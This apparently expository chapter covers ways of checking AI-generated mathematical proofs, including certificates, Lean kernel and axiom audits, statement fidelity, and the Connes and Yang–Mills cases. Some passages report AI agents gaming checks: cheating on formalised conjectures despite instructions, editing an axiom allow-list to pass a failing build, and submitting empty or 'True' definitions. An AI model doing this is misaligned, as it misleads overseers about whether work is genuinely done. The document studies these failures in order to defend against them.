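The check catches any wrong answer at least half the time. If C is wrong, the table D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say d in column j. The reviewer misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Suppose she has tossed all the coins except the one for column j. The entry of Dr in d's row will be some fixed number if that coin gives 0, and that number plus d if it gives 1. Since d is not zero, these two values can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely results of the last toss exposes the error.

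Each trial multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications for 1,000 by 1,000 tables. Twenty trials take about 60 million, or 6% of the multiplications needed to recompute the product. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all twenty trials. The likelihood ratio is therefore over a million, compared with about 3 for the reviewers who judged ChatGPT's abstracts by eye.

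The reviewer must toss the coins after she receives C, because anyone who knew the lists in advance could construct a wrong table that passes on those lists.

### A certificate of 68 gigabytes

A certificate can also be enormous. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

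The colouring for 7,824 is the certificate, and a computer can check it in a second. No valid colouring exists for 7,825, and the number of colourings to rule out has 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues turned the question into a logical formula, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each number is red and two conditions requiring each triple to have at least one red member and at least one blue. Their program split the problem into a million cases, then split those into billions, and found a contradiction in every one. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

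A solver this elaborate could easily contain a bug, so it also wrote a proof as it ran. Each line of the proof either deletes a condition or adds one, and a separate program checks every addition against a fixed rule. An addition that passes cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. The last line is a contradiction, so the original problem had no solution. If a bug had led the solver to the wrong answer, the checker would have rejected a line of the proof.

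The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues compressed it to a 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. Checking the proof takes substantial resources, since even storing it is difficult, but it means that nobody has to trust the solver.

Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information". A schoolchild can understand the theorem, but nothing in the proof explains why the limit is 7,825. For three or more colours, they could only conjecture that a limit exists. A result can therefore be certain but unexplained, even when the reviewer understands every concept in its statement.

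### What Lean does with a proof

Most theorems don't reduce to a finite list of cases. For these the certificate is a proof in a formal language such as Lean's. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. The following is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
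  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It holds that for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof term. Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the sense in which "whole number" is a type of data, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement:

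1. The kernel confirms that the statement is well formed. Since p and q are propositions, "p and q implies q and p" is one too.
2. It reads `fun h` as "suppose h is a proof of p and q".
3. By the definition of "and", `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p.
4. The angle brackets join those two, in that order, into a proof of "q and p".
5. The whole term therefore turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it.

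If the author had written `h.left` first, step 4 would have produced a proof of "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected the term because this differs from the statement. The check doesn't depend on what p and q are about, so p could be a sentence about objects that no human has studied.

Longer proofs work the same way, although hardly anyone writes their terms by hand. Authors write short commands called tactics, which are programs that build the term. A faulty tactic can build a bad term, but the kernel should reject it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, note that Lean's developers kept the kernel small so that people could audit it. A proof that passes and rests on no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the kernel is faulty.

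Formal proof used to be too laborious for most research. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took forty hours. Cook guesses that a research page takes 20 times as much work, so formalising OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes argument would take 132,800 hours of human labour. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. That is elapsed time on a large computing system, so it isn't directly comparable with hours of human labour, but a referee can now reasonably ask for a formal proof.

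AI systems also use Lean while they search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a language model proposes proof steps, Lean tests them, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the system proved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, for a few hundred dollars per problem. This kind of search keeps whatever compiles, so if a file can compile without containing a proof, the search may well produce such a file.

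### What to confirm besides "it compiles"

A reviewer who receives a Lean file should confirm six more things.

- No placeholder stands for a missing proof. The Lean word `sorry` makes the system treat a statement as proved for the time being. It has honest uses: *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how AlphaProof Nexus keeps a stock of proof sketches with gaps and works on them until one has none left. But as *SorryDB* (2026) points out, a file that contains the word still builds without an error.
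- The proof uses only the accepted axioms. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which language models write proofs for Lean to check, allows three: equivalent propositions are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and related elements become equal when a construction merges them. A hidden placeholder also appears in this list, under an axiom name of its own.
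- The file names the exact versions of Lean and its library. Computational Complexity recalls that definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean could break in the next. A reviewer with a different version may see a good proof fail, or check it against altered definitions.
- The proof builds from its source files on a machine the prover never controlled. A report of a successful build is only the prover's word, and files left over from an earlier build can hide a missing piece.
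- A second kernel accepts it. Programmers have written independent checkers for Lean's proof terms, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, unless both programmers misread the same rule.
- The theorem sits in a separate file that the prover could not alter. *LLM2Cert* fixes the statement with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a character, and rejects any proof that arrives with a different one.

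Software can run all of these checks, and none requires the reviewer to understand the proof. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project in which every build checks the axioms behind all 56 declarations and stops if any of those axioms have changed.

Of these checks, the second kernel has the least evidence behind it. In the comments on Computational Complexity's post, one reader said they had heard from better-informed people that bugs in Lean are rare and appear only in examples built to provoke them. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might find a way to exploit one. Neither gave measurements, but a second check takes little effort compared with producing a major proof.

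### How often proofs fail these checks

The clearest measurement comes from Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They gave a small proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 659 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The model either sampled complete proofs or worked inside a tree search, which tries different plans and puts more effort into the promising ones. They then had Lean list the axioms that each compiled proof relied on.

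| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with a compiled proof | Left after the axiom check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

In the largest run, 19 of the 44 proofs depended on a placeholder, although all 44 had compiled and passed the usual scan of the text for the word `sorry`. A known fault in the software around the kernel had hidden the placeholders, but Lean had still recorded them, so they appeared in the axiom list. The table also shows how a loose check distorts comparisons. With sampling, four times as many attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of those five solutions was real.

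This failure rate is not typical. Vamshi and Yang ran the same audit on two other models and three other sets of problems, and found no other successful proof that depended on a placeholder. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 proofs that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had released for a different set of competition problems. None contained a placeholder, but eleven failed a stricter standard because they relied on Lean's compiler for a calculation that the kernel had not checked. A third developer's "released proofs" were problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs. The rates vary so much that a reviewer can't assume one for a system that nobody has audited, and the axiom check takes only one command.

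Telling AI agents not to cheat was not an adequate safeguard in one reported study. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures formalised in Lean, and that 14% cheated despite explicit instructions not to. It doesn't say what counted as cheating. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe what appears to be the same study, and report that 34 of the 71 tasks were accepted because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. The 14% is a share of agents and the 34 is a number of tasks, so both figures may be right.

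An agent can also change the check instead of the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in quantum complexity theory in which the build failed if any theorem used an axiom that was not on a list of expected ones. On 20 May 2026 the build failed because a helper lemma still had a placeholder where part of its proof was missing. An agent assigned to repair the lemma added the placeholder to the list, which would have let the build pass. An audit caught the edit fourteen minutes later, and the project restored the list and proved the lemma. The agent was able to do this because it could write to the file that defined the check. This was the only case the project recorded.

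A successful build can mislead even when nobody cheats. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports on a six-week project in which coding agents translated a C compiler that had been proved correct into Lean. The project appeared to build, but the top-level file imported none of the translated parts, so Lean had compiled only that file. The first full audit also found that 1,091 propositions had been reduced to "True", which anyone can prove. The team fixed both problems before relying on any later check.

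Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, had a similar experience on a small scale while building a system to formalise theorems automatically. In the first run, all five formalisations were empty files, which compile without errors. Porto then required at least one real declaration, and got a definition whose content was again just "True". Each new rule stopped one failure but let another through, five times in all. The six checks would catch an empty file, because the reviewer's own theorem would be missing from it, but they would miss a definition with no real content inside the theorem, because a bad definition changes what the statement means without changing the axiom list.

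### Which claims have certificates

Certificates exist for claims that come down to a finite object and a fixed rule for testing it.

| Claim | Certificate | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Something with certain properties exists | The thing itself | Test the properties |
| A general statement is false | A counterexample | Test that one case |
| A theorem is true | A formal proof | Run the kernel and the six checks |
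| A program meets its specification | A formal proof about the program | Run the kernel and the six checks |

Counterexamples are often the shortest. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that a fifth power cannot be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published one that a computer had found, and a pocket calculator is enough to confirm it:

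$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

*LLM2Cert* applies the same standard to its own models. A model that abandons a theorem as false must supply an exact counterexample, and if the counterexample fails, the model must return to the proof.

A certificate for a program shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

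Causal claims and explanations have no certificate that a program can check. Whether a drug prevented strokes depends on what would have happened to the same patients without it, which no data file records. A program can confirm that a trial's arithmetic is correct, but not that the two groups of patients were alike in every way that mattered. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people may still disagree about whether the proof explains why the theorem is true. Mathematicians generally agree that there is no such explanation in the computer proof that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't be split into two sets without one of them containing a Pythagorean triple.

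There is also no certificate for importance, which depends on what other researchers want to know. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that expert reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, so there is no settled human verdict for a machine to reproduce.

Many AI results combine claims of both kinds. A paper on a new catalyst might include a theorem about how fast a reaction runs in a mathematical model, and Lean could check the proof. Only an experiment could test the paper's further claim that the model describes the real reaction.

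## Checking that the theorem proved is the theorem announced

The kernel can accept an empty definition because it does not check whether a definition matches the usual meaning of its name. In the Goldbach example, it used the file's definition of "even". The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the question mathematicians asked.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition in the Lean file, the theorem stated in the paper and the achievement claimed in the announcement. Any two of these can differ. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in its paper. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the company's Yang–Mills theorem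 is of a kind that the official prize problem excludes.

### What a program can and cannot settle

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that programmers could not prove their programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. Such a proof, he said, concerns an abstract machine that follows its rules perfectly, and no proof can establish that a physical computer behaves like that machine. Six years later, Intel was selling Pentium chips that divided certain pairs of numbers wrongly. Even a program proved correct would have given wrong answers when it divided those pairs on those chips.

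Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's argument to conjectures and conclude that no machine can settle fidelity, that is, whether a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. A program can prove two statements equivalent only if both are formal, so somebody must first write a formal version of Q, called S′. The program can then compare S with S′, but nobody has yet shown that S′ means the same as Q. Adding a third formal version would raise the same doubt. The checking ends only when a person reads one of these statements and judges that it says what mathematicians meant.

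The argument rules out a mechanical proof of fidelity, but software can still help a great deal. Fetzer accepted that people can learn how a physical machine behaves by testing it. A reviewer can similarly test a formal statement by deriving consequences from it and checking whether they are the ones she expected, and software can do most of the deriving.

Software can also prove that a statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over five widely used collections of Lean problems, which developers use to score AI provers. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 (about 8%) were also mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a proof that nothing could satisfy its conditions. Missing hypotheses and wrong translations are harder to certify, because someone has to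 know what problem was intended. The defects pushed the provers' scores both up and down, presumably because a vacuous problem is easy to prove, while even a good prover can't prove a false one.

A language model can read Q in ordinary English without formalising it first, so the regress does not apply. Its opinion, like a specialist's, is not a proof, so it is useful to know how often each is wrong. In *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), AI instances read one of OpenAI's Lean developments to work out exactly what it formalises. A reviewer who does not read Lean could start from a report of such a reading.

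People also don't have to repeat this judgement for every claim. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics that most Lean projects build on, already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis, which is that every point where the zeta function is zero, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the one in Mathlib. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof.

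In that case people had settled the meaning of S′ before anyone had a proof, so a program could do the comparison. This counts against Kallel and El Louadi's claim that checking fidelity takes roughly the same effort for each new result. Their claim is more plausible when a result is about something that no library has defined.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18) of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data.

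The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the written part of the proof in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to put the whole argument into a formal language. When he and 21 collaborators finished in August 2014, proof assistants had checked the steps that exhausted the referees. Readers still had to check that the formal statement matched Kepler's claim.

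Kepler's claim is about infinite space, where density is a limit. One measures the share of a large ball that the packing fills, and lets the radius r of that ball grow without end. Flyspeck avoided the limit. In effect, it proved that for balls of radius 1 the density inside radius r is at most

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}+\frac{c}{r}$$

As r grows, the second term vanishes and Kepler's bound remains. This last step is easy, but it lies outside the formal proof, so a person has to check it.

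Flyspeck proved that for every packing there is some constant c for which the bound holds. A stronger theorem would give a single c that works for every packing. The difference is like that between "everyone has a birthday" and "there is a day that is everyone's birthday". If c were 2,000,000 for some packing, the bound at radius 1,000 would be about 2,000.74, which is useless because no density exceeds 1. The formal theorem therefore cannot be used to calculate how many balls fit into a container of a given size.

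Kallel and El Louadi call this the clearest documented case of a misplaced quantifier and write that the intended statement requires a single constant. I think they overstate the damage.

Kepler's conjecture concerns the limit for each packing separately, and c/r tends to zero as r grows, whatever the value of c for that packing. The Flyspeck team also stated in its report that it had formalised the weaker version.

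### Six mismatches to look for

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways a formal statement can differ from the question. The Kepler proof illustrates two of them, and most of the other examples come from the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026.

1. A quantifier is in the wrong place. For each constant in the statement, the reviewer asks whether it may change from case to case, as c does.
2. The statement is a substitute for the original. Somebody has to show that the substitute gives the original back, as letting r grow does for Kepler.
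3. The file defines its own version of a standard term. Mathlib's definitions have had many readers, whereas a local one may have had none. OpenAI's file on a conjecture of Alain Connes has 22 local definitions.
4. The statement covers fewer cases than it should. To avoid paradoxes, Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes. The Connes file defines property (T), a rigidity condition on groups, by looking only at spaces in the same universe as the group. This is probably harmless. For a countable group, any violation of property (T) already shows up in a space small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe.
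5. The condition is right but the object is wrong. In an invented example, a company announces that a country's power grid stays connected after any single failure. The file defines "connected" correctly and proves it for an object called `grid`, but `grid` leaves out half the real lines.
6. The file has its own model of computation. OpenAI's file on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If the local NP accidentally contained only easy problems, almost anything would count as NP-hard.

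### The audit surface of OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra found all ten arguments, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also formalised each argument in Lean.

The release separates the proofs from the statements. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements are the audit surface, the part a person must still read and judge after the machine has checked the proofs. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, and Kallel and El Louadi say the right reader could check it in an afternoon.

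The right reader is hard to find, though, because the twelve statement files contain 218 local definitions for only 38 theorem statements. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for 4 theorems, the closest vector file has 40 for 4, and the file on Ramsey numbers has only 3 definitions. Someone has to compare each definition with its standard meaning, and for the Connes file that takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if the files get longer. Their count is rough, as they admit, because it counts a trivial abbreviation the same as a definition of NP.

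OpenAI's metadata lists the development's review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, although they concede that the label does not prove nobody read them. They contrast it with the unit distance result in May, which had outside checkers from the start (nine by The Decoder's count, rather than five).

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 later outside assessments of the ten results, from a review project they belong to, and found no confirmed error in a main result. The assessments vary in depth, and in one the reviewer asks for major revision of a chapter whose analysis is too compressed to check. One apparent error arose because software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. The bar meant "the event does not happen". The reviewer's objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did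 not apply to the one in the paper. Reviewers who give papers to an AI system as extracted text run the same risk.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

From any group, mathematicians can build an algebra called its group von Neumann algebra, which may lose information about the group. For example, the numbers 0 to 3, written as two bits, form a group when added with carrying, dropping anything beyond the second bit, so that 01 + 01 = 10. They form a different group when added without carrying, because every element added to itself then gives 00. Both groups have the same algebra, since in each case it amounts to four independent complex numbers.

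Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that any ICC group with property (T) can be recovered from its algebra. A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements that play the same role in the group). OpenAI announced infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* that the construction uses the difference between adding with and without carrying. One of the two basic groups has an element that returns to the identity only after four steps, and the other has no such element.

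A critique appeared within a day. In its abstract, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the critic claims to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and found two independent failures. The critic also claims to have formalised both in Lean without errors or placeholders. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the central objection is that OpenAI's groups are not ICC.

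A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators pointed to an apparent mistake in its group theory. They also noticed that the critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-written, but neither observation shows that the critique is wrong.

Kallel and El Louadi take no side in the dispute, which they class under the fifth mismatch. They report that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, and that the doubt is whether the lemmas that establish the condition apply to the groups OpenAI actually built. But the kernel checks this, since the proof would not compile if a lemma did not apply. The theorem asserts that groups with certain properties exist, so a reader who accepts the definitions in the statement does not need to know how the proof built the groups.

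The critic's Lean files do not change this. Unless Lean is inconsistent, it cannot accept both a proof that a group is ICC and a proof that the same group is not. The critic's files are therefore probably about different groups or use a different definition, in which case the critic's formal statements do not match the critic's claim. The critic would have done better to examine the local definitions of property (T) and of the algebra, because the kernel cannot check whether those definitions match the intended concepts.

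The conjecture now looks false whether or not OpenAI's proof is correct. Zhou had drafted a separate counterexample with GPT-5.6 Sol by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's counterexample keeps one component of its groups fixed and changes the other, while Zhou's keeps both components and changes how one acts on the other. The two results are not wholly independent evidence, because both came from OpenAI models and use the same general principle, but Zhou revised and checked the draft and received comments from specialists.

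Zhou's paper gives only a pair of groups, so it does not confirm OpenAI's infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki found one assessment of that proof, which was favourable. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, treats the conjecture as disproved, but it relies on OpenAI's paper and adds no check of its own. By 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi had found no qualified specialist who had read the 223 lines and said publicly what they mean. No specialist appears to have published a detailed ruling on the critique since.

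### A theorem about no gas at all

"Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" and "no even prime above 2 is a perfect square" are both true, because there are no even primes above 2. Logicians call such statements vacuous. An AI prover may well exploit them, because contradictory conditions make any theorem easy to prove.

Kinetic theory, which describes a gas through the motion of its particles, offers a simple case. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a mathematician directed an AI system that formalised a classical result in this field in about a month. The project counted a proof as finished when it compiled without placeholders and used only Lean's basic axioms. That left the fidelity of the statement to the mathematician. The following invented theorem could meet the same standard:

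```
def Thin (ρ : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ x, ρ x < 1

theorem gas_is_thin (ρ : ℝ → ℝ)
    (uniform : ∀ x y, ρ x = ρ y)
    (mass : (∫ x, ρ x) = 1) :
    Thin ρ
```

The announcement reads, "One gram of gas, spread evenly, always has a density below one gram per metre." Here ρ is the density of the gas along a line. The condition `uniform` makes the density the same everywhere, `mass` makes the total one gram, and `Thin` means the density is below 1 at every point.

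Before opening the file, the reviewer writes acceptance tests, which are consequences the result must have if it is the one announced. She chooses one case where she knows the announced claim is true and one where she knows it is false. For example, a gram of gas in a sealed pipe two metres long has a density of ½ gram per metre, so the theorem should cover this pipe. In a pipe half a metre long, the density is 2 grams per metre. The announced claim is therefore false for short pipes, and she wants to find out how the proof arrived at it.

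She then opens the file and reads the definitions before the theorem. The definition of `Thin` matches the announcement, so she moves on to the conditions. The gas in the two-metre pipe has density ½ inside and 0 outside, which violates `uniform`, so the theorem doesn't cover her true case.

Next she checks whether any gas meets both conditions. If the density is zero everywhere, the total mass is zero, and if it is a positive constant, the total is infinite because the line is infinitely long (Mathlib's integral then returns 0 by convention). The total is never 1, so no gas meets both conditions. She can confirm this in Lean by deriving a contradiction from them. She can also replace the conclusion with its opposite, that the gas is not thin, and Lean will accept a proof of that too.

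The author could repair the theorem by confining the gas to a pipe of length L, with L greater than 1. A density of 1/L meets the new conditions, so the theorem is no longer vacuous. It covers the two-metre pipe and excludes the short one.

### Testing definitions in a real file

The same steps work on a research result, but checking the definitions takes longer. Where Mathlib defines the same notion, the reviewer replaces the local definition with Mathlib's and rebuilds the proof. If the proof breaks, she asks the author to prove in Lean that the two definitions are equivalent. An AI system can write this proof, since Lean's kernel will check it.

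Where Mathlib has no such definition, she tries examples whose answers she knows. For ICC, the whole numbers under addition must fail, because in a commutative group each element is conjugate only to itself. The group of rearrangements of the whole numbers that move only finitely many of them must pass. For property (T), every finite group must pass and the whole numbers must fail. She needs groups that must fail as well as groups that must pass, because a definition that every group satisfied would give the right answer for all the groups that must pass.

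A reviewer can test the notion of "same algebra" on small groups. The two groups of four elements, two-digit binary addition with and without carrying, must have the same algebra. The group of rearrangements of three objects and the numbers 0 to 5 added on a six-hour clock must have different algebras, because only the second group is commutative.

She should write her tests before she sees the proof, because afterwards it is tempting to choose consequences she already knows follow from the statement. She should also keep some tests private. If she publishes a test that 100 must be a sum of two primes, someone could add 100 to the faulty list of even numbers 4, 6 and 8, and the definition would pass.

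Tests that derive general consequences from a theorem are harder to game than tests on single examples. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how a reviewer named Sutherland tested Alpöge's proof by trying to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

A reviewer can also test how strong a result is. Erdős conjectured that n points in the plane have at most about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance one, for some constant C. OpenAI's construction in May exceeded this bound by a fixed power of n. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, lists a formal proof of a weaker result by Alpöge, which contradicts the conjecture but does not exceed the bound by a fixed power. The package's description states this difference. Without that description, a reviewer could have found the difference by asking for a fixed number δ above zero for which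 arbitrarily large sets of n points have more than n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one.

The reviewer can run all of these tests without understanding the proof. Alpöge says that he released his argument before mastering the mathematics around it, but the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and a number theorist can read its statement without knowing any of the new ideas. Not knowing a new concept can interfere with the tests only when the concept appears in the theorem's statement. In that case, the reviewer can ask the author to derive a further theorem whose statement doesn't use the concept, and apply the tests to that theorem.

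## A worked case: the Yang–Mills existence proof

In the autumn of 2026, five physicists reviewed an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. They had 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical argument and about a million lines of Lean. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, although Mint quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

The reviewers of the Riemann proof could compare its theorem with a statement already in Mathlib, but nobody had written such a statement for Yang–Mills theory. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, jokes that the Lean definition of a quantum field theory is still `sorry`, the placeholder for missing work. The physicists therefore had to work out what the theorem should state before they could judge whether OpenAI had proved it.

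### What Yang–Mills theory is

Electromagnetism describes light and electric forces with a field that has a value at every point of space and time. At each point, physicists can choose the zero from which they measure a certain angle, and this choice does not affect any prediction. In 1953 and 1954, Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills replaced the angle with something closer to the orientation of a solid object.

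This makes the order of operations matter. Turning a dial by 30 degrees and then by 50 gives the same result as doing it in the reverse order. But tipping a book forward and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position than turning it first. As a result, a Yang–Mills field acts on itself. Two beams of light pass through each other almost undisturbed, whereas gluons, the particles of the Yang–Mills field that binds quarks together, pull on one another. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory contains only the field, without quarks or other matter.

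In the 1970s, physicists built the Standard Model, their theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, on Yang–Mills theory. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment, so few physicists doubted the model while mathematicians waited for a proof.

### What "existence" asks for

In quantum theory, a prediction is an average over every configuration A that the field could have. Each configuration counts with a weight that depends on its action S(A), a number that is large when the field varies sharply. For a measurable quantity O:

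$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,dA}{\int e^{-S(A)}\,dA}$$

The difficulty is in the symbol dA, because nobody knew how to define an integral over all Yang–Mills fields in continuous four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists avoid this problem by replacing spacetime with a finite grid. If opposite edges join up, a grid with 10 points along each side has 10,000 points and 40,000 links between neighbours. The strong force needs eight numbers for each link, so the average is an ordinary integral over 320,000 variables. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of variables by 16, but the integral is still well defined.

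A proof of existence must show that these averages approach a theory as the spacing shrinks to zero and the grid grows to fill all of space. The limiting theory must satisfy a list of axioms. For example, it can't have a preferred direction, although the grid has several, and it can't give negative probabilities. It must also be Yang–Mills theory, rather than some other theory that satisfies the same axioms.

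Tadeusz Balaban did much of the groundwork in the 1980s. His method repeatedly averages the field on a fine grid to get an effective theory on a coarser one, controlling the errors at each step. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) credits him with progress towards controlling the limit of small grid spacing in four dimensions. It also warns that the relation between measurable quantities in the coarse theory and those in the continuum is unclear even in two dimensions, where mathematicians have a good continuum theory. So a proof could control the coarse theory well without establishing which theory it had constructed.

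### How the mass gap differs

A theory has a mass gap if its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Electromagnetism has none, because the photon is massless. The gap affects how quickly a disturbance's effect on measurements elsewhere weakens with distance. In a theory with a gap m, the effect falls off roughly as e^(−mr) at distance r, while for a massless field in four dimensions it falls off as 1/r². With m = 1 and r = 10, these factors are about 0.00005 and 0.01.

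The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem requires a proof of both existence and a mass gap, and existence does not imply a gap. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* cites proofs that a grid version of electromagnetism has a gap in three dimensions but can be massless in four. For the theories in the prize problem, nobody has proved a gap at every strength of the force even on a four-dimensional grid, before taking any limit.

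OpenAI's proof does not address the mass gap. Edward Witten, who wrote the official problem description with Arthur Jaffe, told Mint that a solution to that part is probably "pretty far off". He thought an existence proof had been much closer, and that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s.

### From announcement to acceptance

OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* quotes its claim to a "mathematically rigorous existence proof" for several theories in four dimensions, including quantum chromodynamics (QCD, the theory of quarks and gluons) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model". OpenAI described pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of this work. It said its models had written the argument for pure Yang–Mills by 9 September and that the Lean version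 was complete on 16 October.

A few weeks before, OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and critics had attacked it for bypassing peer review. This time it asked outside experts ("shepherds") to study and explain the results. For the physics it approached David Gross, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering how Yang–Mills forces behave at short distances. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), Gross recruited Jaffe and Michael Douglas from Harvard, Igor Klebanov from Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov from Stony Brook. OpenAI let the committee decide when to release the material.

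Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their progress on 3 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, checking whether its definitions and problem statements agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal treatment.

A physicist can do much of this without following the whole argument. She can compare how the two versions define the grid, the action and the limit, and leave the thousands of intermediate estimates to the kernel. This probably explains how the committee could accept the theorem while admitting that it did not fully understand the text. The committee published the Lean code and its assessment on 10 November but withheld the 1,147 pages.

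### The first theorem was too weak

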